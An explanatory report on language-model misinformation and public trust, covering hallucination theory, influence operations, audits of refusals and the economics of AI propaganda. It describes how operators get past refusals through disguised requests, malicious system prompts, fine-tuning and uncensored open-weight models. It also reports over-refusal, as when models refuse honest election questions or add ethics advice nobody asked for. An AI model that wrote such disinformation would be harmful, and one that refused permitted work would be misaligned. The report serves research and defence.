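# Misinformation written by language models and its effect on public trust

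## What AI-generated misinformation is and how it reaches people

AI-generated misinformation is false or misleading content that a language model has written, in whole or in part. Language models are programs trained on very large amounts of text to continue or respond to text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. Some of the misinformation is accidental, as when a person asks an honest question and gets a wrong answer. People also use language models to produce false text on purpose, such as a fake news article, several hundred comments, or a paper from a research institute that does not exist. Researchers worry that readers might believe false text, and that people who know it is common will stop trusting accurate sources.

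### Four terms

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whether or not the person spreading it means to deceive. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that three popular models, asked in May 2025 for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, gave three different wrong titles. A student who believed one of those titles and copied it into an essay would be spreading misinformation.

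Disinformation is misinformation spread by someone who knows that it is false or misleading. In the 1980s the Soviet Union spread the claim that the US government had created HIV in a laboratory. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2005 study in which 27% of African Americans still believed it. Any of them who repeated the claim sincerely were spreading misinformation but not disinformation, so whether a claim counts as disinformation can depend on who is spreading it.

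The Council of Europe's *Information Disorder* instead distinguishes misinformation, which is false information shared without meaning harm, from disinformation, which requires an intent to cause harm. It also defines malinformation as genuine information shared to do damage. Wardle (2019), one of its two authors, later described misinformation as false content that people share without realising it is false. Intent is hard to establish for an anonymous account and harder still to apply to a program's output, which is a practical reason to leave it out of the definition when a machine writes the text.

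Propaganda is a deliberate attempt to shape perceptions and direct behaviour in someone's interest. It need not be false or hidden. A ministry is making propaganda if it publishes accurate but carefully chosen figures about its new hospitals just before an election.

Goldstein and colleagues define an influence operation as a covert or deceptive effort to influence the opinions of a target audience. The message may be true or false. In 2016, for example, Russia's Internet Research Agency (IRA) used fake Facebook identities to organise both protests and counter-protests outside an Islamic centre in Houston. The protesters were real, but the IRA had hidden its role in organising them.

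### How a language model produces text

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the procedure. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, write the probability of a whole document x with n tokens as a product:

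p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. After "The capital of Australia is", a model might assign most of the probability to "Canberra" and a little to "Sydney", because people sometimes write that too. Operators usually exclude the least likely tokens before sampling. Zellers and colleagues, for example, sampled only from the most probable tokens that together made up 96% of the total probability.

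The probabilities come from training. The program predicts the next word in a huge collection of documents, and after each prediction the training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the actual next word more likely. Large models have hundreds of billions of parameters. After this stage, developers usually train the model further on a much smaller set of examples, for instance to make it follow instructions.

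The first stage of training rewards a language model for producing text that resembles what people have written, without checking whether it is true. A well-written false article resembles such text as closely as a true one does. The model's output is still often accurate, because people tend to repeat true statements often and consistently, which makes them likely continuations. When a fact rarely appears in the training text, the model is more likely to get it wrong, but the prose is just as fluent.

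Kalai and colleagues turn this into a mathematical argument, and it holds even if the training text contains no errors at all. They imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements and half are plausible errors, drawn at random. The model itself serves as the judge: an item counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold. They then prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate on the test) − |V|/|E| − δ

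Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid statements and of plausible errors, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is, which the paper argues is small after the first stage of training. Spelling follows patterns, so a model misclassifies few misspellings and makes few. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if a person's birthday never appeared in the training text, the model has no way to tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. Its misclassification rate then approaches one half, the same as a coin toss, and the lower bound on its error rate approaches one. A related result gives the rule of thumb that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong.

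The bound applies to models that have completed only the first stage of training. Later training could in principle remove many errors, since a program that answered "I don't know" to everything would make none. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes the errors that remain to the way developers grade models. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for an admission of ignorance, so a blind guess at a birthday scores better on average, by 1/365 of a point, than "I don't know." When DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, it gave three different dates in three attempts, none of them in the right season. The explanation based on grading is plausible, but it is an argument about incentives and, unlike the bound, has not been proved.

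### Accidents and orders

Researchers call accidental falsehoods from language models hallucinations. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) traces the idea to earlier translation and summarising systems, and describes the common failure as plausible language without enough grounding in the input, retrieved evidence or relevant knowledge.

When a user asks a language model to write a falsehood, the user provides the claim and the model writes the text. Zellers and colleagues built a model that, given the headline "Link Found Between Vaccines and Autism", wrote the rest of the article. The model was working properly, because its task was to continue the text it was given.

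The distinction matters mostly because the two problems have different remedies. Better training data, web search and answering "I don't know" more often can all reduce hallucinations. They don't hinder a user who wants a false article, and a more knowledgeable model may even write a better one because it will get the surrounding details right. Refusals do hinder that user, and a model usually refuses because its developer trained it to.

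Some cases fit neither description well. A user may request an article against a vaccine and receive one that cites a clinical study the model invented without being asked to. Or someone may plant a false story on the web, where a chatbot finds it and repeats it to a person who asked in good faith. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports, for example, that during the 2026 US midterm campaign, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from a Russia-linked fake video about a Senate candidate.

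### The chain from production to trust

A false text has to pass through several stages before it can have an effect. Someone gets a model to write it, someone publishes it, and other accounts or websites amplify it. People then read it, or chatbots pick it up and repeat it to their users, and beliefs or trust may change. Goldstein and colleagues use a similar sequence to look for places to intervene, but theirs starts earlier, with the building of the model. An older scheme, from Claire Wardle and Derakhshan's 2017 work for the Council of Europe, divides the process into creation, (re)production and distribution. It predates chatbots that search the web and answer in their own words.

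The process by which misinformation reaches people can easily fail. Suppose someone wants a town's residents to believe, shortly before a local election, that the water company has found a parasite in the reservoir and is hiding it.

The model may refuse to write the story, or it may write it but place the reservoir on the wrong side of town, which any resident would notice. These are weak barriers for a determined operator, who can reword the request, correct the mistake by hand or switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision.

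Getting a story to readers is harder than generating it. If an operator posts forty versions of a story from week-old accounts with no followers, the posts reach almost nobody before the platform deletes them. A Russia-linked operation had a similar problem in 2026. It used ChatGPT to build a credible-looking research institute, but its posts reached few people, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*.

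If the story reaches the town's Facebook group, residents may scroll past it. One of them asks a chatbot whether the water is safe. The chatbot may answer from the company's published test results, or it may find the planted article and repeat it.

A resident who reads the whole story may still not change their mind. They may disbelieve it, or they may have distrusted the water company for years, in which case the story adds little. Goldstein and colleagues cite a study of Twitter users in late 2017 that found no substantial effects of interacting with IRA accounts on political attitudes or engagement. The study covered only one platform in one period, and the posts were written by people, but it is a reason not to infer persuasion from the number of posts.

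An operation can also aim to distract people rather than persuade them. Goldstein and colleagues note that it can succeed by crowding out some other story. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, Jackson and Hendrix (2026) interview two Clemson University researchers who measured whether fabricated Russian stories about Ukraine's president changed what people talked about and searched for. In the invented town, a week of argument about parasites might be enough for the operator even if nobody believed the parasites existed.

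Automation acts most directly on the first link, but producing ten times as many articles will not matter much if nearly all of them stop at the second. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that generative AI can raise both the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but still treats their influence on public opinion as an open question.

### Trust in AI systems and trust in news

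The last link contains two outcomes that are easy to confuse, trust in AI systems and trust in news. Trust in AI systems is people's stated willingness to believe or depend on AI. It can differ from reliance, which is what they do in practice. Trust in news is the belief that news reports, in general or from one outlet, are accurate.

Trust in chatbots and trust in news outlets can fall separately. A student who discovers that a chatbot invented a dissertation title has reason to doubt chatbots but no new reason to doubt newspapers. Kalai and colleagues mean this kind of damage when they write that hallucinations undermine trust. A resident who learns that a story about a parasite came from a website imitating the local paper may start to doubt the real paper, and may well ask a chatbot to check its reports. Both kinds of trust could fall if a chatbot attributed a false story to a genuine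 outlet.

Trust in news can also fall when the rest of the chain has failed. Goldstein and colleagues argue that a campaign, particularly a large one, may make people suspicious of authentic sources even if investigators expose it. If the town's residents had seen through the parasite story, some might have ignored the next genuine warning to boil their water. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Industrialized Deception*, call the spread of scepticism from AI-generated to authentic content "trust erosion". Both groups are proposing a mechanism, and surveys and experiments are needed to test whether it operates at any scale. A fall in trust is also not always harmful, for example when people come to trust an unreliable chatbot less.

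### What researchers expected, 2019 to 2022

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, but at first released only the smallest of its four versions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the company feared people would use the larger versions to generate fake news, impersonate others in email and automate abuse on social media. It released the versions in order of size, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, in February, May, August and November, and watched for misuse between releases. It found some talk of misuse on public forums, mostly from people with little technical understanding, and almost no sign that anyone had acted on it. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that they could not see what governments were doing. They also hoped the delay would help the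 public adapt to a world in which it was "prudent to mistrust everything they read a little more".

Zellers and colleagues reached a different conclusion that May after building Grover, a model that wrote whole news articles to order, with headline, author and date. They put the cost of training the largest version at about $25,000, plus $10,000 for the data, well within an adversary's means. Paid raters scored articles from known propaganda sites at 2.19 out of 3 for trustworthiness, and Grover's rewritten versions at 2.42. The raters judged whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, which is largely a question of style, so the result does not show that anyone believed the claims. Because Grover was also the best available detector of its own articles, its makers argued that releasing such models was safer. OpenAI agreed that release had benefits but replied that it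 also enables misuse. It published the full GPT-2 anyway, partly because others had already shown they could replicate it.

GPT-3 followed in 2020. A team at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) obtained access and tried it on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns. CSET's *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, published in May 2021, reported these results:

| Task | What GPT-3 had to write | CSET's assessment |
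|---|---|---|
| Reiteration | Many short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial | Excelled with little human involvement |
| Elaboration | A medium-length story from a prompt such as a headline | Performed well; further training made it consistent |
| Manipulation | A news article retold from a new perspective | Performed reasonably well, in a small study |
| Seeding | New narratives in the manner of the QAnon conspiracy theory | Copied the style easily; followers' response unclear |
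| Wedging | Messages aimed at particular racial, religious or other groups | Credible within minutes with human help; used stereotypes and racist language |
| Persuasion | Messages on leaving Afghanistan and on sanctions against China | With human selection, shifted survey respondents' positions |

In the persuasion task, the share of respondents opposed to sanctions doubled after they read five short messages. People had picked those messages from the model's output, and CSET's conclusion was about such human-machine teams. Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) quoted the CSET researchers' view that no autonomous system of the time could replace the entire IRA. CSET described a future of automated disinformation as plausible but not inevitable. It advised defenders to target fake accounts and other means of distribution, because the text itself was so hard to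 tell from human writing.

Generating text with a language model still required technical skill and access. OpenAI had predicted in 2019 that an easy public interface would open misuse to people without technical training, but could not say when one would appear. Goldstein and colleagues, whose work grew out of an October 2021 workshop of 30 experts, still listed the arrival date of such an interface among their critical unknowns when they published in January 2023, although OpenAI had opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. Anyone who could type a request could now generate text, and by 2026 the companies that run the chatbots were reporting on influence operations among their own users, as in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

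## How language models are steered to write misleading text

Steering is anything a user or developer does to make a model produce a chosen kind of content. Someone who wants misleading text can ask for it directly, ask while hiding the purpose, give a chatbot instructions that apply to every conversation, train a model further, or run an open-weight model privately. Asking takes seconds, but the model may refuse. Running a model privately requires hardware and some technical skill, though no company can intervene.

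### Open and disguised requests

A user can make a plain request by giving the model a claim and a format, such as a local news story about a polling station that has supposedly closed. The model adds a headline, a named official, a quotation and the tone of a small-town paper. Anthropic found that an operator in Bangladesh had written software that asked Claude for invented Bengali news in fixed batches of 15 headlines and three detailed stories.

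Users can also ask a language model for advice on how to mislead people. In *Sword and Shield*, Lim, Shi and colleagues (2025) had 25 people play a game in groups of five, with one player in each group secretly trying to mislead an online forum. These players used a chatbot to write and refine false posts and to plan their next moves. Only five people had this role, so the study shows that people use chatbots in these ways, but not how often they do.

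Language models are most likely to refuse a direct request for misinformation, because the false claim appears in the request. Most chatbot companies also run filters that screen requests and answers.

Users who hide their purpose often give the model a real article and ask it to change the emphasis or rewrite the article for another audience. The model adds the slant in its rewrite. Anthropic traced one such operation to a French advertising agency, which had Claude rewrite the same story in opposite political directions for different readers and add political angles to stories that had none. The operators of a fake Malaysian news site took articles from Russian and Chinese state-aligned outlets, removed the attribution and presented them as independent local reporting. A model might refuse if the new version requires a false statement or if the rest of the conversation reveals the purpose.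 Otherwise the request looks like one that editors, students and press officers make every day.

### Instructions for a whole chatbot

Developers who build a chatbot on another company's model usually write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that software places before every conversation, normally out of the user's sight. A bank might use one to limit its chatbot to questions about accounts. A developer who wants a dishonest chatbot supplies an aim and a tone, and the model writes answers to questions the developer never foresaw. Users may ask those questions sincerely, which gives the model no reason to refuse them, so it would have to reject the system prompt instead.

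In *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models to Malicious Conversion*, Modi, Menz and colleagues (2025) tested whether system instructions could make language models produce health disinformation. They instructed five models to answer health questions incorrectly in a formal, scientific tone and, according to the University of South Australia (2025), to include invented references from reputable sources. They then asked each model ten questions twice. Of the 100 answers, 88 were disinformation, including claims that HIV is airborne and that garlic can replace antibiotics. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2-90B Vision and Grok Beta gave false answers all 20 times, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 8 times.

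The researchers also built a working disinformation chatbot in OpenAI's GPT Store, where the public can share customised versions of ChatGPT, and found others already there. Developers have since replaced all five models, and each score is based on only 20 answers. Still, Claude's result shows that a model can resist such instructions, although Claude did so unreliably.

Some operators now keep their instructions in files that the model reads in every session. Anthropic describes files that list banned words and approved sources, which operators reused almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. One file, from an operation that the company linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates, gave the model the standing mission of dismantling the Muslim Brotherhood worldwide. With such a file, the operator does not have to explain the job each time, but the developer may detect the operation's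 purpose because it is written down.

### Further training and private models

Fine-tuning, or further training, steers a model with examples instead of instructions. The user trains the model on, say, a few thousand articles with the desired slant, and can then get more like them with only a short request.

Developers train models to refuse some requests, and further training can weaken that refusal. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* warns that attackers can change a model's behaviour subtly. A company that offers training as a service can inspect the examples and turn the job down, but someone who trains a downloaded model faces no such check. Outsiders may also plant false material in a developer's training data, as *Generative AI and health misinformation* notes.

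An open-weight model keeps its refusal training when a user downloads it, but the user can remove that training or download a copy from someone who has. There is also no account for the developer to ban. *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), a report by the security company Recorded Future, presents evidence that CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news websites, used models altered in this way. The company identified two "uncensored" versions of Meta's Llama 3 that the network was probably running on its own servers. These had 8 billion parameters, which is small for a language model, but the work was undemanding because most of the articles on the network's newest American sites were stories from real news outlets that a model had rewritten.

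Some open-weight models have weak safeguards even before anyone alters them. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* reports that two older Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, generated nearly all the medical disinformation researchers requested. GPT-4o, which the researchers accessed through Microsoft's Copilot, refused 15 of 50 requests.

### A test of 13 models on election falsehoods

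*Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Chan and colleagues, 2024), published in PLOS One in 2025, is the largest of the audits of plain requests. The team, based mainly at the Alan Turing Institute in London, put 2,200 prompts to 13 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to Llama 3 (April 2024). Half the prompts made false claims about the date or place of voting in British towns, or the identification that voters need. The other half made claims about 50 members of parliament (MPs), for example that one had been arrested for possessing drugs. The team asked for news articles, social media profiles, posts about the news, and replies agreeing with those posts. They did not try to get round refusals.

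GPT-3.5 Turbo then sorted the answers into refusals, soft refusals, incoherent answers and compliance. In a soft refusal, the model writes a response, but one that is more neutral than the user wanted or opposes the requested view. Only Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro openly refused more than 10% of the prompts in any part of the test. Across all 13 models, 12.4% of the answers about MPs were open refusals and 17.5% were soft refusals. Of the answers about voting, 6.8% were open refusals and 21.4% were soft refusals.

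The number of soft refusals probably overstates how cautious the models were. The five oldest models produced 83.5% of all soft refusals and incoherent answers, and refusal training was rare when they came out, so many of these answers are more likely to reflect a lack of skill than caution. The researchers also labelled 100 answers by hand and found that about one in six of those GPT-3.5 Turbo had classified as refusals were something else.

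The three models that did refuse were much more likely to do so when asked to write as a right-wing voter than as a left-wing one. They also refused more often when the text targeted female MPs rather than male ones, and Labour MPs rather than Conservatives. Williams and colleagues warn that public trust could suffer if models decline to write from some political viewpoints.

The team also asked 50 honest questions about elections. Llama 2 and Gemma refused some of these too. Gemini 1.0 Pro refused none of them, although it did refuse some harmful requests. The journal version adds that the models refused some honest questions because they lacked up-to-date information. All 13 models are now out of date, none came from Anthropic, and every prompt was in English.

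### Why refusal is hard to train

Two hundred of the 2,200 prompts used by Williams and colleagues ask only for the profile of a left-wing or right-wing resident of a British town. Another 250 concern an MP who has approved a new nuclear power station, which is hardly defamatory. Williams and colleagues call such requests "dual-intent", meaning that honest and dishonest people make them in the same words, and they do not claim that models should have refused all their prompts. A satirist, a novelist and a teacher preparing a lesson on fake news might all want the same invented article. Anthropic found one Kenyan operator who used a single template both for political posts disguised as spontaneous public opinion and for advertising retail brands.

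The text itself may not reveal that it is misleading either, because a model could check each sentence and find nothing to correct. For example, an article about the town with the reservoir from the previous section might report that 41 customers have complained about the taste of the water since March, that the company has published no parasite test this year, and that a neighbouring town had to boil its water in 2019. Every sentence could be true, and most readers would still conclude that the reservoir was contaminated. The article misleads by leaving out that nobody has fallen ill and that the company's filters remove the parasite.

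To train a model to refuse requests, a developer has to show it which ones to decline and which to accept. For bomb-making instructions, the subject alone is usually enough to decide. For misleading text, much depends on facts outside the request, such as who will publish the text, under whose name, and how many other accounts will post something similar. Williams and colleagues therefore doubt that safety can come from the model alone. They suggest that developers and social media platforms look for patterns of misuse across many requests, since a single prompt may reveal little.

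A developer can make a model more suspicious, but the model then becomes less useful to honest users. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tests models on claims from information operations and on 50 plain political facts, such as Finland's joining NATO. Anthropic's Haiku, a small version of Claude, complied with only 70% of the harmless requests because it kept adding unrequested advice about journalistic ethics. Part of its good score on the harmful claims therefore came from general caution. The Ministral models, from the French company Mistral, were too compliant, accepting harmful requests almost as readily as harmless ones.

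*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found a similar tension in 21 open-weight models, using safety tests that were not specific to misinformation. Models that complied with fewer harmful requests tended to refuse more harmless ones. Each model family tended to keep the same balance across generations and sizes, which suggests that the balance depends more on the developer's choices than on how capable the model is.

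### Newer audits

In November 2025, much of the team behind the health-chatbot study tested six chatbots through their ordinary public interfaces. *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* (Modi, Alex and colleagues, 2026) used 90 prompts on six false health claims, such as that vaccines cause autism. Thirty prompts asked directly, and the other 60 disguised the request through either "characterisation" or "fictionalisation". Two reviewers counted an answer as disinformation if it presented the false claim as fact, without a correction or disclaimer. The table gives the number of such answers out of 30.

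| Chatbot and model | Direct | Characterisation | Fictionalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude (Sonnet 4.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini (3.0 Pro) | 0 | 30 | 28 |
| Copilot (GPT-5) | 14 | 21 | 25 |
| Meta AI (Llama 4) | 14 | 28 | 24 |
| Grok (Grok 4) | 19 | 10 | 25 |

On the direct prompts alone, Gemini tied for safest and Grok ranked last. Across all 90 prompts, however, Gemini produced disinformation in 58 answers and Grok in 54. Gemini's safeguards seem to have responded more to the phrasing of a request than to its content.

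Copilot and ChatGPT ran closely related OpenAI models but got very different results, so what a company builds around a model may matter as much as the model. Safeguards can also get worse. Copilot rejected every direct prompt when researchers ran the same test in 2023, but not in the later test.

ChatGPT's and Claude's clean records are encouraging, but they do not refute the earlier study, because this one tested requests from ordinary users rather than standing instructions from a developer. Most of the models in the table now have successors.

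Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that, in the company's own tests, Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately to 100% and 99.8%, respectively, of 600 election prompts, half of them harmful and half legitimate. In longer simulated conversations that imitated an influence operation step by step, the figures fell to 94% and 90%. The drop is consistent with a purpose being harder to recognise when a user spreads it over several messages.

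The company also tested whether models could plan and run a whole campaign without human prompting. With refusal training and other safeguards in place, its latest models refused nearly every task. Without them, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, a more powerful model, each completed more than half of the tasks, so the safeguards had limited these two models more than any lack of ability had.

*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026), a smaller audit, found ChatGPT less reliable, with the model complying with 8 of 18 requests about disinformation and censorship. In one answer, ChatGPT first refused to help identify or suppress dissidents, then described how an AI surveillance system would do it. Checking only for refusal wording would have classified that answer as safe.

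*DeflectBench* (2026) asked four models for fallacious arguments and recorded whether each answer was a refusal, carried disclaimers, named the fallacy it was using, or did none of these. GPT-5.5 and a Claude model both refused most requests, but when they complied, GPT-5.5 was over 40 times as likely as the Claude model to write the argument with no warning. The other two models almost never refused.

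### Partial refusals in real operations

A model's warning helps only if the user leaves it in the text. In one operation that Anthropic linked to Russian state media, Claude marked some claims as unverified, and the operator told it to remove the caveats and present everything as confirmed. Modi and colleagues' reviewers would have rated Claude's first version, with its caveats, as safe.

Other operators settled for a milder version of what they had asked for. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. The story was still misleading, but the refusal may have protected the people the story would have named. The same operator used Claude to score staff articles partly on their politics. When Claude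 pointed out the political weighting, the operator gave the weighting a neutral label and kept the scoring.

In the Malaysian operation, Claude identified one document as material for political defamation and refused parts of the work. The operator negotiated what Anthropic calls "sanitized wording" and kept building the same system.

These cases involve Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not its more powerful Fable and Mythos models. The company says it chose the cases because they were notable, not because they were typical. They also involve people who kept trying after a refusal. A user who gave up after one refusal would leave investigators little to describe, so we can't tell from these cases how often a refusal makes someone stop.

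Even if a model refuses completely, the operator may go elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user with links to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without its help. The user's other reports mentioned locally run copies of DeepSeek and Qwen, both Chinese open-weight models.

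## What automation changes in cost and volume

An operator who has found a model that will write propaganda still has to decide whether using it is better than paying people to write. In *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, CSET researcher Musser (2023) collected job advertisements and press reports about Russian operations from 2014 to 2022 and put writers' pay at only $1.41 to $9.53 an hour. Musser then estimated when a language model would save a propagandist money.

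### The cost of one post

Suppose an office pays its writers a wage of w per hour, and each of them writes r posts an hour. A post then costs w/r. If a language model drafts the posts and a person checks them, each usable post costs

(g + w/v) / p

Here g is the cost of generating one draft, v is the number of drafts a person can check in an hour, and p is the share of drafts worth posting. Dividing by p accounts for the cost of rejected drafts. If only half the drafts are usable, the office pays for two drafts to get one post. Musser's model has the same form with different symbols.

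Take a wage of $10 and a writer who produces five posts an hour, so that a handwritten post costs $2.00. If a draft costs $0.01 to generate, a person can check 60 an hour and half are usable, a machine-drafted post costs (0.01 + 0.167) / 0.5, or about $0.35. The two methods cost the same when

p = (g + w/v) / (w/r) = 0.177 / 2.00 ≈ 0.09

The office could therefore throw away ten drafts for every one it posted and still save a few cents. The table shows what happens when one of the assumptions changes.

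| Arrangement | Cost per post |
|---|---|
| A person writes every post | $2.00 |
| A model drafts, a person checks 60 an hour, half are usable | $0.35 |
| The same, but generation is free | $0.33 |
| The same, but 90% of drafts are usable | $0.20 |
| The same, but the person checks only 10 an hour | $2.02 |
| Nobody checks, and every draft goes out | $0.01 |

Checking accounts for 94% of the $0.35 cost. Free generation would therefore save only two cents, while a checker who needs six minutes per draft would wipe out the whole saving from automation. Checking 60 drafts an hour is also a generous assumption, because it is twelve times as fast as writing, and Musser assumed checking was two to ten times as fast. That range came from studies of programmers who accept or reject suggested code, and nobody had measured the speed of propagandists.

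### Musser's estimates and prices since 2023

In Musser's sources, writers produced between 5 and 25 posts an hour. Musser drew 10,000 random combinations from ranges like this one and estimated that a human-written post cost $0.44 on average. At the 2023 prices of the developers OpenAI and Cohere, a short post cost between $0.0006 and $0.0024 to generate. A person working with a model became cheaper than a person alone once about 25% of the model's drafts were usable, though this threshold ranged from 12% to 51% depending on the assumptions.

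If 75% of drafts were usable, the operator would save about $3 million over ten million posts, or two-thirds of the writing bill. This estimate is even less certain, ranging from $430,000 to $9.4 million. Some governments work on that scale. Musser calculated from data released by Twitter that operations linked to Serbia and to Saudi Arabia had each posted about 17 million times. A language model would have saved little on many of the Saudi posts, because they were automated quotations from the Quran.

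Musser also asked whether a company could make its model too expensive for propagandists by catching them and closing their accounts. If human writers were their only alternative, the company would need about a 4% chance of catching them with each output. But if an open-weight model could produce usable drafts 70% of the time, compared with 75% for the company's model, monitoring could add at most about $740,000 to the cost of ten million posts before propagandists switched. Training a model from scratch would make sense only for campaigns of more than about 410 million posts.

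These prices are now out of date. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) describes the cost of generating thousands of messages through a developer's paid interface as negligible. Anyone with a good home computer can also run a small open-weight model. Generation was already a tiny part of the total cost, so making it cheaper changes little. Better drafts matter more, and so would removing the need for a person to check them.

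Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, tried to automate the checking as well as the writing. Four small models wrote 11,520 replies to Reddit discussions in the voices of eight political characters, such as an aggressive and sarcastic far-right one. A version of one of the four then scored every reply for style, tone and political stance. Olejnik concluded that fully automated production was within reach of small groups and even individuals. The experiment shows that the whole process can run on ordinary hardware, but no person confirmed the scores, and some of the replies came from a version of the model that scored them. The scores also didn't measure whether the replies would convince anyone.

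The formula leaves out quality, which may matter more to some operators than money. Musser notes that stilted phrasing and badly translated idioms have often exposed foreign operations, and that language models rarely make such mistakes. *InfoOps Bench* points out that the models can also write in dozens of languages at little extra cost. For example, an office in St Petersburg no longer has to find someone who writes Bengali well to post in it.

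### Accounts and audiences

Musser's model covers only the text, and Musser says that maintaining a large network of fake accounts often costs more than writing for it. If an account costs a to set up and makes m posts before the platform removes it, we can add a/m to the cost of each post in the formula, whether a person or a model wrote it.

If an account costs $5 and lasts for ten posts, both invented figures, it adds $0.50 to the cost of each post. A handwritten post then costs $2.50 and a machine-drafted one $0.85, with most of that $0.85 going to the account. Posting more may raise the cost per post if it leads the platform to notice and remove accounts sooner. An account that lasts for only two posts adds $2.50 to each, more than the human writer's labour.

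In August 2026, X announced that it had uncovered about 200,000 fake accounts that it suspected were Chinese (Nitzberg, 2026, *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*). Only 200 of them had been posting about American AI and energy policy. Accounts must be fairly cheap for anyone to hold so many, but an operator who keeps them together can lose them all at once.

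Staffing figures from before language models suggest that writing was only part of the work. Williams and colleagues report that the IRA had a team of 400 and published almost 1,000 items a week at its height during the 2016 US election. That is about two and a half items per person per week, while workers in the industry were supposed to write at least five posts an hour. Either the count misses most of what they wrote, or they spent much of their time on other things.

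An operator also needs an audience. According to Jackson and Hendrix, the Clemson researchers tracked 11 invented stories that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, and his wife had made luxury purchases. The Russian campaign behind them, known as Storm-1516, used social media influencers to take each story to people likely to believe it, much as a marketing company would. On average, a story accounted for about 8% of the conversation about Zelenskyy on X in the week after it appeared. One person could have written all 11 stories in two weeks, so a shortage of text can hardly have limited the campaign.

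### DCWeekly before and after AI

The best evidence of what happens when a real operation adopts a language model comes from DCWeekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet. In December 2023 the BBC and Clemson University exposed it as part of a Russian operation. The site's journalists did not exist, and most of its articles were probably filler to make it look genuine. The operators placed invented stories among them, including one about Zelenskyy buying luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people repeated that story on social media, including some members of the US Congress.

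Until about 20 September 2023, the operators copied articles from other sites, mainly The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, and often replaced the original outlet's name with their own. Then they began using a model to rewrite articles, largely from Fox News and Russian state media. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues dated the switch in *Generative propaganda* (2025) by finding when the wording stopped matching anything else online, although the facts, quotations and pictures still matched.

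The published articles also contained notes generated by the model. One article from the first day included a statement that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it and that its views were not necessarily those of Fox News. Other notes mentioned a cynical tone towards NATO, or a slant in favour of Donald Trump. Some included an importance score for the source article, so the operators were probably also using a model to choose stories. These mistakes suggest that nobody was checking the articles closely, and skipping that work would have removed most of the cost in the formula.

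Wack and colleagues had collected almost everything on the site before its exposure, and they analysed the 22,889 articles published from April to November 2023. Output had fallen sharply in the two months before the site switched to AI, so they used the busier months before that fall as the baseline to avoid exaggerating the effect. Daily output in the AI period was 2.4 times that baseline.

To measure the range of topics, they used a program that sorts words into 28 topics and estimates how much of each article belongs to each one. They then calculated every article's entropy,

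H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the article that belongs to topic i. Entropy is zero for an article entirely about one topic and highest for one divided equally among all 28. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, and Wack and colleagues concluded that the site was covering a more diverse set of topics. But an average of this kind measures how mixed each article is. A site with one article on each of 28 topics would score zero, despite its range.

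The change of sources is better evidence of a wider range. The old method limited the operators to outlets that already had the slant they wanted, whereas a model could add that slant to a story from anywhere. Scores from a second program, which rated how likely each article was to concern a given subject, also shifted between June and October. The average score for guns rose from 0.29 to 0.69, for crime from 0.61 to 0.83 and for international news from 0.70 to 0.83, while US domestic news fell from 0.57 to 0.39. Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October would have changed any news site's coverage, but the increases for guns and crime remained after the researchers allowed for mentions of Israel and Ukraine.

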